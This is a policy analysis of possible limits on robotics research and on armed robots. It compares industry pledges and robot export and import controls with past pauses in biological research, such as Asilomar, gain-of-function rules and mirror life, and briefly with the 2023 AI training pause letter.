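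*AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reports that the president, Sung-Chul Shin, made that promise almost at once, and that the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April. The public dispute lasted five days, but Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* reports that Walsh had been asking KAIST for answers since early March. Walsh said the university's reply left "some questions unanswered".

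The boycott worked because a university needs visitors and research partners, and the signatories could withhold both. They had far less power over Hanwha. Their demand was also modest, since they asked for a promise and did not require the centre to close or admit inspectors. Shin denied that KAIST had ever intended to build such weapons, so the boycott may have changed the university's plans or may only have led it to state them publicly.

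### What became of the 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six robotics organisations pledged not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help anyone else do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed the letter from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. The organisations also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look for technical features that could reduce the danger. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, but said they took no issue with existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

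Companies that signed the pledge not to weaponize their robots could still work with armies or police on other kinds of robots, as noted by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Another subsidiary of Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, was already developing an armed walking robot for military use. Ghost Robotics did not sign. The Verge's *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations* (2022) reported that arms manufacturers had put guns on its robots, and that its chief executive said the company never tried to restrict what customers did. Unitree signed, but The Independent's *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs* found no apparent safeguard against arming its robots, only a warranty that excluded damage from unauthorised changes.

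Armed Unitree robots have appeared repeatedly since then. In May 2024 China's army took two robot dogs, of about 15 and 50 kilograms, to an exercise with Cambodia, Janes reported. According to the NZ Herald, state television showed one of them, with Unitree's name visible on it, firing a rifle. Kharon, an American firm that investigates security and sanctions risks, describes an army video from April 2025 in which a Go2 carries an automatic rifle. In July 2025 a college in Chongqing publicised a training exercise with two more armed Unitree dogs, one carrying a rocket launcher. US Marines had also tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher, in November 2023. Some of the footage online is fake, including a widely shared video of Unitree humanoids at shooting practice that DW found was AI-generated.

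Unitree says that it does not sell to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. Universities are one possible route, since Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, said in December 2022 documents that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree had promised two months earlier to review customers' plans, so it either did not learn of this purpose or sold the robots anyway.

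Boston Dynamics has kept closer to its word, although armed forces and police also buy its robots, which its pledge allows. It won a contract to supply its robot dog, Spot, to the Dutch defence ministry, and *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) describes Spot's growing use by American police. A harder case came in 2026, when the company planned to sell Spots to a police supplier that could have fitted them with flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. A former employee told reporters for Semafor's *Worker backlash over ‘flash bang’ grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* that the company's ethics committee had at first approved the sale. Staff objected that police might use the robots against protesters. Boston Dynamics said that its terms would have ruled this out, but it cancelled the deal because of the risk to its pledge.

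Staff lost the next dispute. In September 2026, about 300 of the company's at least 1,400 employees signed a petition against supplying Spots to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE nevertheless got four modified robots for about $1.3 million through a partner company, according to Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal*. The robots are unarmed, and ICE says it will use them to inspect tunnels and other hazardous places. The pledge had helped employees argue against the grenades, but it gave them little basis for opposing the sale of camera-equipped robots to an unpopular customer.

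It may also offer little protection against a robot that is dangerous without any attachment. ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026) describes a promotional video in which a Unitree "guardian" humanoid faces an intruder with a knife. Unitree has not said whether the robot acted on its own or followed a script.

The pledge made a difference at one company, where managers knew about a particular sale and employees were willing to complain. It did not keep rifles off another signatory's robots, and firms that never signed can compete for military work. eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reports that one of these firms, the American start-up Foundation, has discussed military roles for its humanoids, potentially including armed roles, with US officials.

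### What a broad ban would give up

The best measurements of what robots do for people come from factories. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American districts that had adopted robots at different rates. Districts with one standard deviation more exposure to robots, a fairly typical gap, had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. In Germany, workers with more exposure had less physically demanding jobs and less disability. But the American districts with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol.

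Graetz and Michaels (2018) estimated in *Robots at Work* that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which compounds to about 5% over the 14 years. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it shrank.

Evidence on care for the elderly is thinner. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied Japanese nursing homes and used regional differences in subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts and found it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the economists thought was consistent with a lighter workload. Many care robots are simple devices that monitor a bed or help lift a patient, so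 these results are only weak evidence of how useful a humanoid carer would be.

Who would lose from a ban depends on what it covered. A ban on all robotics research would leave existing machines in place but stop improvements, which would hurt factory workers in dangerous jobs, customers who would have paid lower prices, and nursing homes that can't find staff. Limits on open code would hurt small laboratories more than large arms companies, which can pay to develop their own code. Some low-skilled workers might gain if fewer robots competed with them.

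A ban on legged robots alone would do little harm to factories, where most robots are fixed arms. It would hurt people who now send a legged robot into danger ahead of them. In a statement quoted in WHDH's *ICE purchasing Boston Dynamics robots to support operations* (2026), Boston Dynamics lists gas leaks, unexploded bombs, collapsed structures and search and rescue among Spot's uses. Fiorillo (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, cited an Associated Press report about a police robot dog on Cape Cod that was shot several times and was credited with preventing possible bloodshed. Such episodes are persuasive but much weaker evidence than the factory studies, because they do not show how often a legged robot prevents an injury that a wheeled robot or a cautious officer would not have.

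### Three places to draw the line

A rule could restrict robots by what they can do, regardless of their intended use. Inspectors can measure speed, range or load, and US and Chinese export rules set technical thresholds of this kind. But capability is a poor guide to danger. A weight limit of 30 kilograms would cover the larger robot dog from the Cambodian exercise but not the Go2, which weighs about 15 kilograms and carried a rifle in the 2025 video. It would also cover Spot, which weighs slightly over 30 kilograms, even when Spot is sent to a gas leak. Stricter thresholds would cover more weapons but also more rescue robots.

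Intended use is closer to what people worry about, and both the KAIST promise and the pledge relied on it. A rule based on intended use protects civil research even when a soldier could use the results. But intentions are easy to misstate, and they can change after a sale. Boston Dynamics can stop updates, end licences or sue, but only after a customer has broken its terms. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, told FedScoop that if immigration agents misused a robot, the practical check in the moment would be the agent holding the controller. "Use" can also be vague. Boston Dynamics' ethics committee and some of the company's employees considered the same robot and grenade but disagreed about whether the sale was acceptable.

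Governments and companies can instead restrict who gets the technology. A seller can check a buyer's name more easily than a buyer's plans, and a list of restricted buyers could have flagged North University of China. But these lists don't prevent resale. HongShan, an investor in Unitree, said that if someone obtained the robots from third parties, this was beyond the company's control. Lists also treat everyone at an institution alike, so a university that does weapons research loses robots for its medical engineers too. And they can't restrict access to a public thesis or a free download, since nobody checks who is reading or downloading it.

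All three lines work badly for basic research, which produces general capabilities that anyone could use for purposes not yet known. They work better near the end of development. A law against fitting guns to legged robots would not restrict their use in nursing homes or gas inspection. Target-selection software is harder, because code that finds a person under rubble can also find a soldier behind a wall. A ban would have to forbid connecting the code to a weapon but leave the detection itself legal.

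## Have bans on research worked in other sciences?

Basic research is the hardest stage to set limits on, but biologists and governments have tried several times. Since 1974 they have paused or forbidden work on recombinant DNA, flu viruses, human cloning, heritable changes to embryos and mirror life. Some of these rules held much better than others.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to genes from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. New methods soon let researchers use bacteria to copy genes from almost any organism. Some researchers worried about what would happen if one of these bacteria escaped and settled in someone's intestines.

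Berg gathered seven colleagues at MIT in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would splice DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the most important splicing technique, so they were asking for restraint in their own work.

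Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the pause. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists from several countries, along with lawyers, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and worked out how to resume the research. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched the precautions to the danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and a few were still not allowed.

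The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of the world's biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines for their grant holders in 1976. They relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy covering all biohazards.

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* records that critics have called the whole process too alarmist, while admirers see it as successful self-regulation. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, a history of science magazine, Berg said the pause had been right at the time but that he didn't know whether he would call for it again. Nobody can show that the pause prevented an accident, but it lasted only seven months, and the work that followed created an industry.

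### Flu viruses

In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. By January 2013 several countries had reviewed their safety rules, and most of the researchers could resume. Those with American funding had to wait for the US government to set its conditions.

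The US funding pause of October 2014 covered research on flu and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It followed accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax. Scientists outside the United States could continue if they didn't take American money. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a procedure to review the riskiest proposals individually.

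American policy has been unstable since then. The government introduced a stricter policy in 2024 and quickly rescinded it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). Research institutions had already prepared to comply from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. That month, an executive order instead suspended the riskiest federally funded work.

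The suspension became a ban in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work on a biological agent that could do serious harm to society and that aims at, or has a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes, such as a virus that spreads more easily, resists a drug or infects a new species. Projects that only might lead to one of these outcomes can go ahead after an independent review. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the review body and detailed guidance existed.

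The policy has two large gaps. It doesn't forbid privately funded research, which would need a new law, and it doesn't restrict purely computational work unless a listed foreign institution or person takes part. It also depends heavily on researchers' honesty, because they make the first judgment about whether their own project is dangerous. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they decide it isn't. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

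In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson supports the ban. In *Headwinds and harm*, he separates work on natural viruses, which he thinks scientists have a duty to study, from work that makes viruses more dangerous. He challenges his opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from the second kind. The challenge is fair, but the policy's drafters concede in a footnote that some of the research will contribute to medical countermeasures. The two sides partly disagree about which experiments belong in which category.

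### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. She was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, so anyone trying to clone people could expect many failed pregnancies and sick babies. In January 1998 a group of European states signed a binding protocol against human reproductive cloning, and many countries passed their own laws. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because states disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research too. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a child.

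Nobody has credibly shown that a child has been cloned. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that it had cloned one, but it never produced evidence. Human cloning no longer looks biologically impossible, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people want a clone. Most infertile couples have other ways to have a child, and researchers who wanted cloned cells could often work with embryos they never implanted.

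More people want heritable editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that the child and the child's own children carry the change. It could prevent diseases that run in families. It is illegal in 70 countries, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). In 2015, an international summit of scientists said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had settled the questions of safety.

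He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, went ahead anyway, and in 2018 he revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he said he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts both strands of DNA at a chosen point. Several studies have since found that such cuts can cause large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

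The norm did not stop the first scientist determined to break it, but the reaction seems to have deterred others, since nobody else has publicly claimed to have produced a gene-edited baby. That restraint is now under pressure. A newer method called base editing can change a single letter of DNA, and Hunt describes two new studies that used it on human embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley of investors, scientists, entrepreneurs and interested parents. Some attendees wanted children to be smarter and stronger as well as healthy.

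NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) profiles one of the new companies, Origin Genomics in New York. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to gather enough evidence to change the law in the United States, where Congress has long barred the drug regulator from considering experiments with edited embryos. NPR also met a couple who had donated embryos to the company and invested in it. The woman carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple had tried to select an embryo without the mutation, but they found only one and lost the pregnancy. The law professor R. Alta Charo told NPR she fears that clinics will offer editing in countries with looser rules.

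### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. DNA twists to the right, and proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control it. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients, but the scientists who studied the problem thought a sturdy one might still thrive outside the laboratory.

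Those scientists published their warning in the journal Science in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of them had earlier seen creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal. One, Kate Adamala, had been one of the four lead scientists on a large US government grant for mirror cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*.

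They wanted a narrow ban. Their starting points for discussion, listed in slides from the US National Academies, were that nobody should create mirror bacteria given what is known now, but that work on synthetic cells and on mirror molecules for medicine should continue. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Two years later the restraint has continued, though much of it is informal. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations for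 governments. One of its four co-chairs heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

But nobody could have broken the rule yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the creation of mirror life is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Two years of compliance is therefore weak evidence that the ban will hold once mirror life becomes possible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, fear that someone might dismiss the warnings or hope to use the organism as a weapon, and they note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell.

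Scientists also disagree about restricting the steps that lead to a mirror cell. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for drugs, but it could also become part of a mirror cell. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker suggested a mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while another thought it was too early to settle on measures to reduce the risk. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks. But a narrow line close to the finished organism leaves little room for error. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

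### The cases side by side

| Case | Forbidden act | Who decided | How long | Who obeyed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Leading researchers in the field | July 1974 to February 1975 | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar |
| Bird flu, scientists' pause | Making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals | 39 flu researchers | January 2012 to January 2013 | The signatories, who included both original teams | Safety reviews in several countries |
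| Flu, SARS and MERS, US funding pause | Federal money for work expected to make these viruses more dangerous | US government | October 2014 to December 2017 | Scientists with federal money | Review of each risky proposal |
| Dangerous gain-of-function work, US | Federal money for work likely to have any of seven outcomes | US government | Suspension from May 2025, ban since July 2026 | Binds only those with federal money | Still in force |
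| Reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned child | National parliaments, European states by treaty | Since the late 1990s in many countries | Apparently everyone | Still in force |
| Heritable embryo editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Lawmakers in 70 countries | No end date | Nearly everyone, but not He Jiankui | Still in force, though start-ups want to change the law |
| Mirror life | Creating a mirror organism | Researchers first, then some funders | Since December 2024 | Everyone so far, but nobody can do it yet | Still in force |

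### Why some pauses held

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 needed only a few laboratories to cooperate. The specialists knew one another, and the people who called for restraint were the ones most able to do the experiments. CRISPR spread much more widely, so a scientist could edit an embryo with a fertility clinic's help and without asking the field's leaders, as one had done by 2018.

Shared funding helped enforce several of the pauses. A biologist who ignored the NIH guidelines risked losing the grants that kept the laboratory open. Funders cannot threaten Origin Genomics in this way, because it has private investors. The 2026 policy extends funders' power to work they do not pay for, by requiring universities that take federal money to report all dangerous work. A company that takes no federal money can ignore the policy, although this may count against it if it later applies for federal funding.

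There was little demand for clones or mirror bacteria. Demand for recombinant DNA was strong, but the pause lasted only seven months, and researchers could do most other experiments in the meantime. There is real demand for embryo editing, and the ban on it has no end date. It is the only one of the five cases with both a known violation and companies working to reverse the ban.

A ban is also more likely to work if everyone can tell what it forbids. Berg and his colleagues described two types of experiment that any molecular biologist would have recognised. A pregnancy with an edited embryo is equally easy to define. A "substantial risk" of a more dangerous virus is harder to define, and two honest virologists could fill in the American form differently.

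Asilomar gave researchers an agreed way to resume their work, as did the safety reviews of 2013 and the case-by-case procedure of 2017. Congress has provided no such route for embryo editing. It bars the regulator from considering applications, so better evidence can't lead to approval, and an impatient company has a reason to go abroad. Yet the cloning bans have lasted without a way to resume research, probably because so few people want one.

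Mint's columnist offers a similar list to explain the restraint on mirror life, and adds that no state had staked its competitive position on creating it first. He thinks the pause might have failed if any one of the conditions had been missing. Five cases can't establish that, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. A field with little commercial demand also tends to have few laboratories and to rely on public money.

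### Robots against the same conditions

Robotics meets almost none of these conditions. Chinese companies alone have produced more than 400 humanoid models, and small groups can work from open designs. No single funder controls the field, and military funders such as DARPA are unlikely to withhold money from research that might be useful to soldiers. Demand from factories, police forces and armies is strong.

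A ban on robot research can define the forbidden act clearly if the rule is narrow. For example, inspectors can recognise a rifle on a robot dog. "Dangerous locomotion research" would be much harder to define than the seven outcomes in the American virus policy, because a better robot leg has no single harmful property comparable to drug resistance in a germ.

Conditions for resuming research are easier to propose than to apply. Ronald Arkin's proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons would last until researchers knew whether robots could spare civilians better than soldiers do. Someone would have to design a test of this, and armies would have to share results that they normally keep secret. Containment would not work as it did at Asilomar either, because people could download a robot's software even if the prototype stayed behind a fence.

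A close parallel to mirror life in robotics is a machine that could copy itself from raw materials in the open. No such machine exists, it would be fairly easy to define, and it has no obvious customers, so researchers would give up little by renouncing it now. But they would face the same problem as the biologists with the mirror ribosome, because manufacturers want robots that assemble other robots, and each improvement in those robots would bring the self-copying machine a little closer.

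### General AI models

A ban on training the largest general AI models would apply to few laboratories, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, which need specialised chips. But a ban that also covered research on algorithms, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, would have to bind thousands of people. A ban could define the forbidden act precisely, such as a training run above a fixed size, though that limit would become less effective as algorithms improved.

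The other conditions are mostly missing. Investors and customers pay for the work, and governments see it as a source of national power. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer stopped in response. The request was clear and the proposed pause was shorter than Asilomar's, so the letter probably failed because of the missing conditions, above all the strength of demand. Many signatories also did not run the laboratories they wanted to pause, whereas Berg, Cohen and Boyer were pausing their own experiments.

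It is also unclear what evidence should end a pause in AI research. Biologists at Asilomar could breed a bacterium that died outside the laboratory and check that it did, but AI researchers have no comparably reliable test of whether a much more capable system would be safe.

### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The scientists who obeyed the biology pauses were mostly academics with public grants. Funders could bind them through contract conditions, and colleagues could punish them by refusing to publish their work or cooperate with them. But companies and armed forces now lead much of robotics. A robot maker answers to its investors and customers, and an army's laboratory may not publish its work. Academic pressure worked on KAIST but had little influence on Hanwha, its partner in the arms industry.

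Armed robots also differ from mirror bacteria and enhanced flu viruses in whom they endanger. Either microbe would threaten the scientist who made it and that scientist's family and country, which gives rival states a shared reason to hold back. An armed robot mostly threatens other people, which is why an army wants it. Armies sometimes give up a weapon, as they did with blinding lasers, but that ban did not restrict laser research.

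Embryo editing is the closest of the five cases to robotics because private companies are pushing hardest for it, the benefits to customers are easy to understand, and the work can move abroad. Even so, a company that edits embryos needs doctors, patients and a regulator's approval before it can sell much at home, whereas a company that sells robot dogs already has customers.

### Did the pauses hold only because few people wanted the forbidden thing?

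Sceptics can argue that the rules themselves did very little, because almost nobody stood to gain from cloning a child and mirror bacteria offer little that mirror molecules don't. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly contrasts mirror bacteria, which do not exist and appear to have no substantial benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when scientists raised the alarm. On this view, a ban on robots or AI would fail as soon as people had to give up something valuable to comply.

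The record supports much of this, since none of the five cases shows a permanent ban that lasted long against strong commercial or military demand. Embryo editing comes closest to testing this, but serious companies have appeared only recently, as the technique has become more precise.

But recombinant DNA doesn't fit, because ambitious scientists wanted to do those experiments and rivals could have overtaken anyone who waited, yet all of them apparently waited. The flu researchers also gave up a year of work they considered valuable, and Adamala and her colleagues abandoned a goal that some of them had pursued for years. People can hold back from research they want to do if they themselves believe it is dangerous and the pause is short or narrow.

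A ban can also reduce demand. Investors have little reason to fund a product that is illegal in 70 countries, and without investors there is no industry to lobby for it. An early ban may be part of the reason demand for edited babies stayed low for years. This effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how many companies would have started without the law.

A ban can stop an industry from forming only if it comes before there are customers. This is a serious problem for robots, because armed drones and legged robots already have customers. The biology cases give little reason to expect a broad halt on these machines to hold. They give more support to an early, narrow ban on machines that nobody sells yet, such as robots that copy themselves in the open, and to short pauses with a stated test for when work can resume.

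## Which restrictions on robots have countries adopted?

By December 2026 several governments had restricted robots, but most of the restrictions applied to importing, exporting or selling finished machines. The United States keeps new foreign models of mobile robots out of its market. China will soon require licences for certain exports. The European Union sets conditions for products sold on its market, whoever makes them. None of these measures is a pause in research like the one biologists observed in 1974, though some make research harder.

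### The American import ban

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications in the United States, barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the American market. It did so by adding "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk (FCC, 2026). Equipment on the list cannot get a new FCC authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. The list began in 2021 with Chinese companies such as Huawei and Hikvision. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission had no say in the addition because it must carry out what the national security agencies determine.

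The definition is broader than the word "advanced" suggests. As the law firm Steptoe explains on Mondaq (2026), it covers a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move about on the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles.
- It works at a distance from a human operator, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 lb (2 kg), including any docking station.
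- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, wired or wireless, which is far slower than ordinary home Wi-Fi.
- It runs on software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

Many household machines meet all six criteria. The FCC has confirmed that the ban can apply to robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers (National Law Review, 2026).

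The definition leaves out cars, trains, underwater vehicles, and medical devices such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs. It also leaves out fixed robots such as welding arms, so it doesn't cover most robots in American factories. It excludes drones only because the commission had already listed foreign ones in December 2025.

A robot counts as foreign unless it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total cost of its components, a test taken from government purchasing rules. A humanoid assembled in Texas would therefore be foreign if imported parts, such as motors and gears, made up 40% of that cost. The 65% threshold will rise in 2029, to 75% according to Mondaq and to 70% according to National Law Review.

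The ban covers complete robots, whereas for drones the government also listed critical components. *准入式贸易管控* (蒋, 熊 and 叶, 2026), an analysis of the listing by Chinese lawyers for exporters, treats this difference as important. An American company can still import foreign joints, but if it imports too many, its own robot counts as foreign.

The rule names no country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that it is widely understood to target China. Allies get no general exemption, so a new robot dog made in Switzerland needs the same approval as one made in Hangzhou. Conventus Law warns companies to expect scrutiny even of products designed or manufactured in allied countries.

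Models the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on sale, and people can keep using robots they already own. This protects Unitree for now. 聯合新聞網's *美國禁止進口人形機器人 宇樹：不影響現有產品、但後續或無法銷美* cites the company's prospectus, which lists its G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and its Go2, B2 and A2 robot dogs as already authorised. The United States accounted for 13% to 20% of Unitree's revenue in each period the prospectus covers.

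But this protection becomes less useful as the products age. A waiver lets makers update the software of authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029, but hardware changes need a separate waiver. Without one, a company that redesigns its robot's legs every year would have to keep selling the old design in the United States. 蒋 and colleagues think this harms firms that depend on the American market and often revise their products much more than ordinary trade controls do.

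### The security flaws behind the ban

The security agencies argued that someone could use foreign robots to spy on Americans or could take control of the robots remotely, and that the country depended too much on foreign suppliers. They cited three cases, which National Law Review describes. In early 2026 somebody found a flaw that gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live video, audio and maps of people's homes. In September 2025 researchers or hackers published a way to take over Unitree robots and use each one to look for others nearby, which could let an attack spread from robot to robot. An April 2025 report described a possible pre-installed back door in foreign-made robot dogs that would let an outsider watch through the camera and control the robot.

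These are good reasons to regulate robot security, but a ban based on origin is an awkward way to do it. Regulators can decide whether a robot is foreign without examining its software, so an American robot with the same flaw could be authorised, while Unitree models that are already authorised remain on sale. The ban also doesn't restrict what federal agencies buy, although a hacked robot in a government building could be more useful to a spy than one in a home.

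Supporters of an origin test can answer that an inspection only establishes what the software does today. The manufacturer can change it with an update, and a foreign government might order the manufacturer to do so. This argument is serious, but the waiver weakens it by letting foreign makers keep updating the robots already in American homes. But stopping the updates would have prevented anyone from fixing the known flaws.

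### How a foreign robot can get in

The maker of a new foreign robot can apply for a "conditional approval", which only the Department of War can grant. The application must reach the government by 1 January 2028. It must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, list the robot's parts and where each comes from, and identify any part that has a single supplier. It must also explain why the company doesn't make the robot in the United States and include a dated plan to start or expand manufacturing there, with the planned investment for the next one to five years.

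Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) reports that the department has been granting approvals in batches since September, and according to Conventus Law, these approvals have no expiry date. The rule therefore works more like a licensing requirement than a ban for companies that can meet the conditions. A Chinese company could also apply, but it would have to persuade the American military that it posed no unacceptable risk.

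### Industrial robots and the October finding

The fixed robots that the FCC left out may still face trade restrictions. On 28 October 2026, President Trump declared in a proclamation that imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on such grounds. The underlying investigation began in September 2025 and also covered machine tools, industrial ovens and laser cutters, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026).

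The Commerce Department found that the United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery, and that US factories produce less than the country uses. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the department also cited cybersecurity, because this equipment routinely stores sensitive data.

In the proclamation, Trump ordered officials to negotiate with trading partners and report within 180 days, or by about 26 April 2027. It imposed no tariffs or quotas, but he can add them, or fees, afterwards. One reason to wait was that American manufacturers depend on the imported machines, so a tariff meant to strengthen American industry would first have raised its costs.

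### China's export licences

China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced the export licences for legged robots on 30 November 2026, to take effect on 29 December. The rules set different thresholds for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on the ends of their legs.

| Feature | Robots on feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | At least 80 kg at rated load with the battery, or 65 kg without the battery | Same |
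| Temperature | Works stably at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of these thresholds. Some press accounts leave this unclear, but the official text, reproduced in full in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), is explicit. For example, a 20 kg robot dog that can run at 20 km/h needs a licence even if it can't jump.

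The communication threshold is harder to interpret because the announcement doesn't define "radio". In English, the word could include Wi-Fi, which nearly every robot has. The Chinese word, 电台, normally refers to a radio set of the kind that soldiers or ships carry. This narrower meaning is more plausible, because the other thresholds would hardly matter if Wi-Fi counted.

The controls also cover joints, meaning units that combine a motor, gears and electronics. A joint needs a licence under this heading only if it is specially designed for one of the controlled robots and produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque (turning force) and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight.

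The rules set no performance thresholds for software or technology. Global Times (2026) reports that they cover four kinds of software for legged robots: operating systems, simulators, platforms that link robots to remote computers, and systems that collect data and train models. They also cover ten kinds of technology, including robotic arms, dexterous hands, navigation, and the coordination of several robots as a swarm.

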